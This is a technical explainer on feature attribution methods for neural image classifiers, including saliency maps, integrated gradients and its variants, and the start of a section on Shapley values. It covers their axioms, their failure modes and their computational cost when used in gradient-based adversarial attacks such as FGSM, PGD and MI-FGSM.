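# Integrated gradients, SHAP and other feature attribution methods, and what they cost inside adversarial attacks

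## What are feature attributions and gradient-based attacks?

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of the model's input. For an image classifier, it is one number per pixel, usually viewed as a heat map over the picture. An adversarial attack alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Many attribution methods and many attacks begin with the same calculation, the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. Some attacks use a full attribution where others use the plain gradient. This takes more computation, and whether it makes the attack stronger depends on what the attribution measures and which step of the attack uses it.

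### Scores, gradients and attributions

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ with $N$ features and returns a numerical score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, since every pixel has three colour values. A neural network usually computes the score first as an unnormalised value, called the logit, and then as a probability, by rescaling all the logits so that they are positive and sum to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits, because the probability of one class can rise merely because the logits of the other classes fall.

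The raw gradient is the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ for each feature $i$, taken at the input itself. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. Close to a given image, a linear function with the gradient as its weights approximates a deep network's score. They took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and called the result a saliency map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. The maps also contain information about where objects are. Combined with image segmentation, they located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with 46.4% error, although the network was not trained on object positions. The winning entry, which was trained on positions, had 29.9% error.

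A large derivative does not mean that a feature did much, since the feature's own value may be close to zero. Gradient times input corrects for this by multiplying the two:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. Zero is the baseline here, a reference input that represents the absence of information. With a different baseline $x'$, the factor $x_i$ becomes $x_i - x'_i$. The sign of the product shows whether a feature counts for or against a class, which an absolute value hides.

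In a linear model this estimate is exact. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the gradients are 1.05 and 10, and gradient times input gives contributions of 105,000 and 10,000, which add up to the predicted 115,000. This property is called completeness, and it means that the attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which here is zero. The same calculation works on images. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020), which uses a linear classifier of handwritten digits, nearly every pixel of a 3 contributes positively to the class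 "3", and most pixels of a 6 contribute negatively to the class "1".

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that all attribution methods meeting three conditions agree on linear models. The method must be complete, give zero to features that never affect the output, and give a sum of two models the sum of their attributions. On a linear model, any such method equals the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline. On a smooth curved model, it can differ from this product by at most $L\,d\,M/2$, where $M$ measures how curved the model is, $d$ is the number of features and $L$ describes how strongly the attribution reacts to changes in the model. This bound is weak for a photograph, where $d$ is over 150,000, so it does not settle how much the methods differ on a real network.

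### Adversarial examples and the sign step

An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong, although it lies close to one that the classifier gets right. Closeness usually means that no feature changes by more than a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, written $\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. A common limit for photographs is 16/255, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps that an ordinary image file can store.

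Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many features. If a linear model has $n$ weights with average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With a thousand features, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on each change, the shift is 1. With the same limit and average magnitude, the shift grows in proportion to the number of features.

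Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats a network as if it were linear near the input:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's probability for $y$ shrinks. The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by the full $\epsilon$. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this is the most damaging change the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With the same $\epsilon$, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits.

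A network is only roughly linear, and one large step can overshoot. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the obvious repair: take many small steps, compute a fresh gradient at each, and clip the result so that it stays within the limit. This is iterated FGSM, or I-FGSM. The version that most researchers now use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

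$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any feature that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the permitted range. PGD also starts from a random point within that range. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs the projection because a random start and a free choice of step size can carry it outside the range, while I-FGSM can stay inside by setting $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps.

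Mądry and colleagues also tested whether an attack could do much better than PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR10, two datasets of small images. The attack ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better solutions than PGD does. The conjecture has experimental support on small images but no proof. If it holds more widely, an attribution that is itself an average of gradients is unlikely to help an attack find much better solutions, at least when the attacker can compute the target's gradients directly.

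### White-box and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. Attackers without this access sometimes query the target many times and work from its outputs, but Huang and Kong (2022) note in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* that the many queries make such attacks easy to defend against. A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, and tries it on the target. This can work because different networks learn similar boundaries between classes. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the target misclassifies.

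Attacks that are strong on the surrogate are not necessarily the ones that transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, blamed a kind of overfitting: the iterated attack settles into a peak of the loss that belongs to the surrogate alone. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, carries over part of the earlier gradients into each step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

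The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count in the current step, and setting $\mu = 0$ reduces the method to I-FGSM. Gradient sizes vary a good deal between steps, so the division puts them on the same scale.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran all three attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images, a limit of 16/255 and the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates, in per cent, were:

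| Attack | Steps | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Ten plain steps of I-FGSM make the white-box attack almost certain to succeed, but it transfers worse than a single-step attack. Adding momentum raises transfer slightly above the single-step level, using the same ten gradients. Transfer to ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, stays poor for all of these attacks. I-FGSM is therefore too weak a baseline for judging an attribution-based attack. Wang and colleagues found that several published transfer attacks did not beat established baselines under equal conditions.

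### Which way to move, and how much it contributed

In the investor example, the gradient shows where another 100 dollars would add the most to the final capital. It would add 1,000 dollars in the second investment and only 105 in the first. The contributions show where the 115,000 dollars came from, and the first investment contributed more than ten times as much as the second. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one, and they name adversarial perturbation as a use for the local kind.

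Some sources do not count the gradient as an attribution. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) classes it as a measure of output sensitivity, which shows local tendencies but does not divide a prediction among the input features. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter on methods for images, similarly separates methods that use only the gradient from methods that compare the input with a reference image. In this report, "raw gradient" means the derivative and "attribution" means a measure of contribution.

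Gradient times input shows why this difference matters to an attacker. With a black baseline and pixel values from 0 to 1, every pixel that is not black has a positive value, so multiplying by it keeps the gradient's sign, and a sign step at that pixel is the same as before. A black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever its gradient, so the attack would leave it unchanged even if brightening it would greatly lower the score. With a grey baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is negative for every pixel darker than grey, which flips the sign. An attacker who steps against the attribution to lower the score would then change those pixels in the direction that raises it. The attribution is not wrong in either case, because it measures how much a pixel contributes to the score, not which way to change the pixel.

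*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) points out that the gradient can be zero where the score has levelled off, even for a feature that did much to raise the score. An attribution that uses more than the input might therefore supply a direction where the gradient has none.

### Where an attribution can enter an attack

An attacker can use an attribution to choose which features to alter. This suits attacks that must change few features but may change each one a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built a saliency map from the derivatives of all the class scores and used it to pick pixels in images of handwritten digits. They could make the classifier assign a digit to any other class 97.1% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the features, or about 32 of 784 pixels. An attacker can compute such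 a map once or update it as the input changes. Only the ranking of features matters here, so a measure of contribution suits this use fairly well.

The attribution can also replace the gradient as the direction of each step. Huang and Kong do this with integrated gradients (IG), which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input:

$$x^{adv} = x - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{IG}(S_y, x)\big)$$

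The step has a minus sign because the attack lowers the score of the correct class directly instead of using a loss. Huang and Kong use a black baseline, which avoids the flipped signs. On ResNet-50, the attribution and the raw gradient had the same sign for 68% of pixels on average, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the two steps are different. Huang and Kong do not treat this as a defect, because closer agreement would only strengthen the white-box attack, and their aim is transfer to other models.

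The third possibility is to put the attribution inside the loss, so that the attack tries to change the explanation itself. In general form the attacker maximises

$$J(x^{adv}, y) + \lambda \cdot D\big(A(x^{adv}),\, A(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the attributions of the altered and the original input, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against the ordinary loss. Huang and Kong describe two earlier transfer attacks of this type, Attack on Attention and Attention-guided Transfer Attack. The hope behind them is that different networks rely on similar parts of an image, so that disturbing one network's map will disturb the others. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had a different target: they kept the predicted class the same and changed only the explanation. Either way the attacker has to differentiate $A$. If $A$ already contains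 a gradient, that means differentiating a gradient, a procedure called double backpropagation, which requires second derivatives.

### The unit of cost

A natural way to compare attacks fairly is to count their gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. FGSM uses one, and $T$ steps of PGD or MI-FGSM use $T$. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that an attack of 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, so one gradient evaluation takes about as much as two forward passes.

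If an attribution takes $m$ gradient evaluations, computing it once to choose features adds $m$ evaluations to an attack. Using it as the direction of every step in an attack with $T$ steps takes $mT$. Putting it inside the loss takes still more computation, because each step must also backpropagate through the attribution. The increase can be large, since Wang and colleagues use 10 steps for attacks that accept any wrong class and 300 for attacks that aim at a particular one. To match computation, an attribution-based attack with $T$ steps should be compared with a gradient attack that is allowed $mT$ evaluations. The gradient attack should be free to use them sensibly, for instance by averaging gradients over nearby inputs, since simply taking more plain steps can make transfer worse.

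## What does a raw gradient miss, and how do integrated gradients recover it?

When a model's score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for features that contributed to the score, and multiplying it by the input cannot recover their contribution. Researchers call this saturation. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging gradients along the path from a baseline to the input, which takes many gradient evaluations instead of one.

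### A score that has levelled off

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and illustrated saturation with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of image classifiers. It returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore rises with slope 1 from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the score rises by 1, and the whole rise is due to $x$, the only feature. Yet the derivative at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. This is correct for small changes, since moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the score, but it gives $x$ no credit for the rise from the baseline.

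Large classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 for the correct class as photographs fade in from black. The output climbs early and then hardly changes. In an example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023), the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path from the baseline to the image. Logits have no upper limit, so the cap on probabilities at one can't fully explain the flattening.

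### The integral and its numerical error

IG follows the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and says how far along the line a point lies:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the points on the line are darker copies of the photograph, so $\alpha = 0.3$ gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the average derivative over these copies, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the photograph. Economists had used the same formula, called the Aumann–Shapley method, since the 1970s to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

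In the example, the point at $\alpha$ is $x = 2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score.

Nobody can integrate a real network's gradient exactly, so in practice a sum over $m$ interpolation points replaces the integral. The version in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* places the points at the right-hand ends of $m$ equal intervals:

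$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 5$ the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The first two lie on the slope and the other three on the flat part, so the sum is $2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.8$, which is 20% too low. With $m = 1$ the only point is the input itself, and the formula reduces to the gradient times the difference from the baseline, which is 0 here. The placement of the points also matters. Four points at the midpoints of four equal intervals (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) happen to give exactly 1.

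Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually approximate the integral to within 5%. For a translation network, which was highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. They advise users to add up the attributions, compare the total with the difference between the two scores, and take more points if they disagree. The check takes little compute and is worth doing, but it has no fixed threshold. Sturmfels and colleagues, who used 500 points, suggest judging the gap against the size of the output. Because the check tests only the total, it also misses errors that cancel, as when one pixel's attribution is too high and another's is too low by the same amount.

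### What the axioms require

The main argument for IG is axiomatic. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that would show which attributions are right, but found none that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from unnatural test images. They instead listed properties that any reasonable method should have.

Sensitivity imposes two requirements. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The raw gradient fails this requirement on $f$. Second, a feature that the score does not depend on must get zero attribution. Later papers call this second requirement the dummy axiom.

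Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same score for every possible input must get the same attributions, however different they are inside. For example, the following two networks are equal everywhere:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both implementations of the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the network layer by layer, give different attributions for the two implementations. They replace derivatives with finite differences, and the chain rule does not apply to finite differences, so their results depend on how the function is implemented.

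Linearity concerns combined models. If a model's score is $a$ times one score plus $b$ times another, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. The last axiom is completeness, and the proof that IG satisfies it takes three lines. Let $g(\alpha) = S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

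Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG attributions, and integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0) = S(x) - S(x')$. For IG, completeness also implies the first half of sensitivity. If only one feature differs from its baseline, every other feature's attribution is multiplied by zero, so that one feature must receive the whole difference $S(x) - S(x')$.

The last step of the proof requires some smoothness. The 2017 paper assumed only that the score is continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with a bounded rate of change, which include common deep networks, provided that the function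 is differentiable at almost every point of the line itself.

That last condition can fail. Suppose the score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. At the input $(1.01, 1)$, $x_1$ is the larger feature all along the line, so IG gives it all the credit. At $(1, 1.01)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_2$. At $(1,1)$, the line runs along the crease of the function, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG is undefined. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proved that IG can change abruptly with the input in this way on networks with ReLU or max units, but not on models with a well-behaved gradient. These jumps cause problems when differentiating IG.

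### Is IG the only method that satisfies them?

The straight line is one route among many. Integrating the gradient along any other route $\gamma(\alpha)$ from baseline to input gives what the literature calls a path method:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

All of these are complete, by the same proof, but they divide the total differently. Lerma and Lucas use the score $x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path within the unit square, and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line splits the score evenly, while a path that goes along the $x_1$ axis and then straight up gives everything to $x_2$.

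The 2017 argument for IG had two steps, and both turned out to have gaps. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. The second was that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike.

For the first step, Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing costs. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that in cost sharing, more demand never makes a project cheaper and no participant's share is negative. A classifier's score can go down as well as up, so negative attributions have to be allowed, and allowing them also permits paths that double back on themselves. On $x_1 x_2$, a path that goes once anticlockwise around the unit square and then to $(1,1)$ by way of $(1,0)$ gives −1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. These attributions satisfy all four axioms, even though $x_1$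 gets negative credit for a score that it can only raise. No monotone path, where every feature moves in a single direction, can produce this result, and neither can an average of such paths.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. IG and the Shapley value both belong to this class. The Shapley value averages over every order of switching features one at a time, and it can divide the same score differently from IG, for instance on $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

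The gap in the second step is more of a technicality. The symmetry axiom requires two interchangeable features to get equal attributions only when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight whenever the axiom applies and curved otherwise. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line, which seems right.

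IG is nevertheless unique under somewhat stronger assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that each of the following sets leaves IG as the only possibility:

| Starting assumptions | Added axioms | What the added axioms require |
|---|---|---|
| A monotone path method | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Symmetric features get equal credit; changing a feature's units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, changes nothing |
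| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the features, credit measured from a zero baseline is proportional to their values |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's derivative never exceeds another's, its credit per unit of change does not either |
| None | A rule for products of powers, continuity | In $x_1^{100}x_2$, with a zero baseline, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the credit; better polynomial approximations of a score lead to its attributions |

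The third set covers ReLU networks only if it also includes non-decreasing positivity or uses a version of monotonicity without derivatives. The fourth set covers only functions that a power series can represent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also showed that as each ReLU is replaced by smooth curves that match it more and more closely, the attributions approach those of the original network, as long as almost all of the line avoids the creases.

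How much these theorems matter depends on the added axioms. Proportionality is natural for investors who pay into a common fund in the same currency, but a pixel is not obviously like an investor. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think that the axiom suits cost-sharing better and that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. The theorems show that IG is a principled way to divide a difference in scores, but not that it is a good direction for an attack.

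### The choice of baseline

These results hold for any baseline, but the choice of baseline can completely change the attributions. In the example of $f$, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 makes the attribution zero, because the score has already reached its maximum at 1.

Black pixels are the best-known case. Suppose the score for a single pixel is $1 - x$, so darker pixels score higher, and the pixel is black ($x = 0$). With a black baseline the attribution is $(0 - 0)\cdot(-1) = 0$. With a white baseline it is $(0 - 1)\cdot(-1) = 1$. Both satisfy completeness, because the score changes by 0 from the black baseline to the pixel and by 1 from the white baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues show that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph get no attribution. A baseline of any other constant colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

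They also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient arrives with a level of 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, although that level would be fatal. The zero in the baseline was supposed to represent missing information, but in this model a blood sugar of zero is highly informative.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends choosing a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. The second condition rules out adversarial examples. An attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions measured from that picture would contain traces of the microscope. The paper recommends a black image as the baseline for photographs and, for text, an all-zero vector in place of each word's numerical representation.

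Sturmfels and colleagues examined several alternative baselines and found a flaw in each. The image farthest from the input in pixel values has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy of the photograph better fits the intuitive idea of missing detail, but it gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise matches the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels get almost no attribution. One can also average the attributions from a black and a white baseline, but this takes twice as many gradient evaluations.

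Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, extend this averaging to a whole distribution $D$ of baselines, usually the training images:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $U(0,1)$ means that $\alpha$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each sample draws one baseline and one point on its line, so $k$ samples take $k$ gradient evaluations, without computing a full IG for every baseline. The attributions sum to $S(x)$ minus the average score of the baselines. For instance, if the baselines for $f$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average score is 0.5 and the attribution at $x = 2$ is also 0.5. Sampling introduces random error, so expected gradients converge more slowly than IG with the same number of samples. Sturmfels and colleagues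 consider it subjective whether removing the blind spot is worth this drawback.

### Noise on the flat part of the line

The flat part of $f$ adds nothing to the integral in one dimension, but it adds noise in an image. The score is flat along the line when the sum $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial S/\partial x_i$ is close to zero, which can happen when large individual terms cancel. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the slope along the line is close to zero for the last 70% of the way, while the gradient remains large. They also found that gradients at different points of the line tend to resemble each other, so the spurious contributions do not average out. Taking more interpolation points does not remove these contributions, because they are part of the exact integral. Most later variants of IG try to reduce this noise.

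The simplest remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the resulting gradients. It uses neither the line nor the baseline. It smooths out fluctuations but does little about saturation. At $x = 2$, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, only about 2% of the samples land on the slope of $f$, so the average derivative is about 0.02. For an attacker, it has one advantage over IG: the result is still a gradient, with no factor $x_i - x'_i$ to set it to zero or flip its sign. SmoothGrad can also be applied to other attribution methods, and applying it to IG takes $n \cdot m$ gradient evaluations.

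Guided IG changes the path by moving only some features at each step. Of the features that have not yet reached their final values, it moves the 10% with the smallest derivatives towards the input. Delaying the features with large derivatives is meant to give those derivatives time to shrink. Guided IG is still a path method, so it remains complete. But its path depends on the model, so the path for a sum of two models need not be the path for either of them, and linearity is no longer guaranteed. Because the path can also stray far from the straight line, Kapishnikov and colleagues force it back to the line at a number of anchor points. The anchors hardly mattered for ordinary photographs but were essential for retina scans, where Guided IG without them did worse than plain IG.

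Walker and colleagues keep the straight line and change the weights. Their integrated decision gradients (IDG) multiply the gradient at each point by the slope of the score along the line, so that the flat part counts for little:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{dS}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Both derivatives are taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. IDG lacks some of IG's axiomatic properties, although Walker and colleagues state that it has them all. Its attributions add up to the integral of $(dS/d\alpha)^2$, not to the difference in scores. For $f$, the slope along the line is 2 on the first half, so IDG gives 2, although the score rose by only 1. Doubling a model's score would also quadruple its attributions, which violates linearity. These failures matter little for a heat map, where only the ranking of the pixels counts.

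IDG depends heavily on a short stretch of the line, so evenly spaced points work poorly for it. Walker and colleagues therefore first run the network forwards at evenly spaced points to see where the score rises, then put most of the gradient evaluations there. In their illustration, 50 points placed this way gave a map as good as one from 600 evenly spaced points. They report that this placement makes only a minor difference to ordinary IG, so it is not a general way to reduce the computation IG needs.

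A method with a similar abbreviation, IDGI (important direction gradient integration), divides the change in score over each step among the features in proportion to their squared derivatives. The shares at each step add up to that step's change, so the attributions sum to the total change in score by construction.

### Paths that are themselves attacks

Other variants use the model to determine the baseline as well as the path. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) picks a reference image of another class, then alters the input step by step so that its representation in the network's second-to-last layer moves closer to that of the reference. The end point is the baseline, and the method integrates the score's gradient along the same route back to the input.

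Zhuo and Ge's small example is the score $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(3, 3)$. On the straight line from $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so IG gives $x_2$ no credit. The IG² path ends at $(0, 1)$ instead, and $x_2$ gets some of the credit. Each step of IG² takes two gradient evaluations, one to find the path and one to integrate along it. The result depends on the class of the reference image, so Zhuo and Ge average over several references. With five to ten references, IG² takes 10 to 20 times as many gradient evaluations as IG with the same number of steps.

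The descent is effectively an adversarial attack. Zhuo and Ge say it follows the same procedure as PGD without the projection. Two other methods, adversarial gradient integration (AGI) and AttEXplore, explicitly build their paths from adversarial examples.

The most recent of these variants, *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (SIGMA), by Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), needs neither a baseline nor a reference image. At each step it shifts every pixel value up or down at random, runs the network on the result and on a second image with the opposite shifts, and moves the input in whichever direction lowers the probability of the predicted class. It stops when that probability is below 1%, so it also ends in something like an attack. The final images are still recognisable to people, and Henry and colleagues used them as training data to make a classifier more robust.

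SIGMA computes a gradient at every step and rescales it so that its entries add up to the drop in probability at that step. This makes the attributions complete, but completeness means little here, because any list of numbers with a nonzero sum can be rescaled to have the right total. The rescaling also divides by the sum of the derivatives, in which positive and negative values can cancel. When that sum is close to zero, a single step can dominate the map, and when it has the wrong sign, that step's contributions are reversed. Averaging over several random paths, seven in the experiments, should reduce these errors.

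The table gives the cost of one attribution for each method, where $m$ is the number of points or steps on a path:

| Method | Gradient evaluations | Extra forward passes | Can one input's points run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | none | – |
| IG | $m$ | none | yes |
| SmoothGrad, $n$ noisy copies | $n$ | none | yes |
| Expected gradients, $k$ samples | $k$ | none | yes |
| Guided IG | $m$ | none | no |
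| IDG with adaptive points | $m$ | about $m$ | yes, after the forward passes |
| IDGI | $m$ | none | yes |
| IG², $R$ references | $2mR$ | none | only across references |
| SIGMA, 7 paths | $7m$ | $14m$ | only across paths |

The last column affects running time even where the counts are equal. A graphics processor can handle many of IG's interpolation points at once, because they are all fixed in advance. In Guided IG, each point depends on the gradient at the previous point, so 200 steps for one image have to run one after another.

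## How do SHAP and related methods measure a feature by removing it?

SHAP and related methods need only a model's outputs, whereas integrated gradients need a model whose gradients the user can compute. SHAP and related methods replace some features with values that stand for missing information, run the model and record how the score changes. A feature's effect can depend on which other features are also missing, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every added feature.

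### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion removes one feature at a time, for instance by setting it to zero, and takes the drop in the model's score as that feature's attribution. With $d$ features, it needs $d + 1$ forward passes, one for the intact input and one for each removal.

Removing one feature at a time fails when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose the score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and removal sets a feature to 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, even though removing both lowers the score to 0. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the attributions are too large instead. Removing either feature lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets an attribution of 1, and the two add up to twice the score.

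*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. They differ in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarise the results. Occlusion summarises them poorly because it removes each feature only while all the others are present.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one by one, and each gets credit for how much profit rises when they arrive. An employee's credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

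For a classifier, the employees are the features. A coalition $C$ is the set of features that are present, and $v(C)$ is the score when only those are present. If $P_i(\pi)$ denotes the features that come before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

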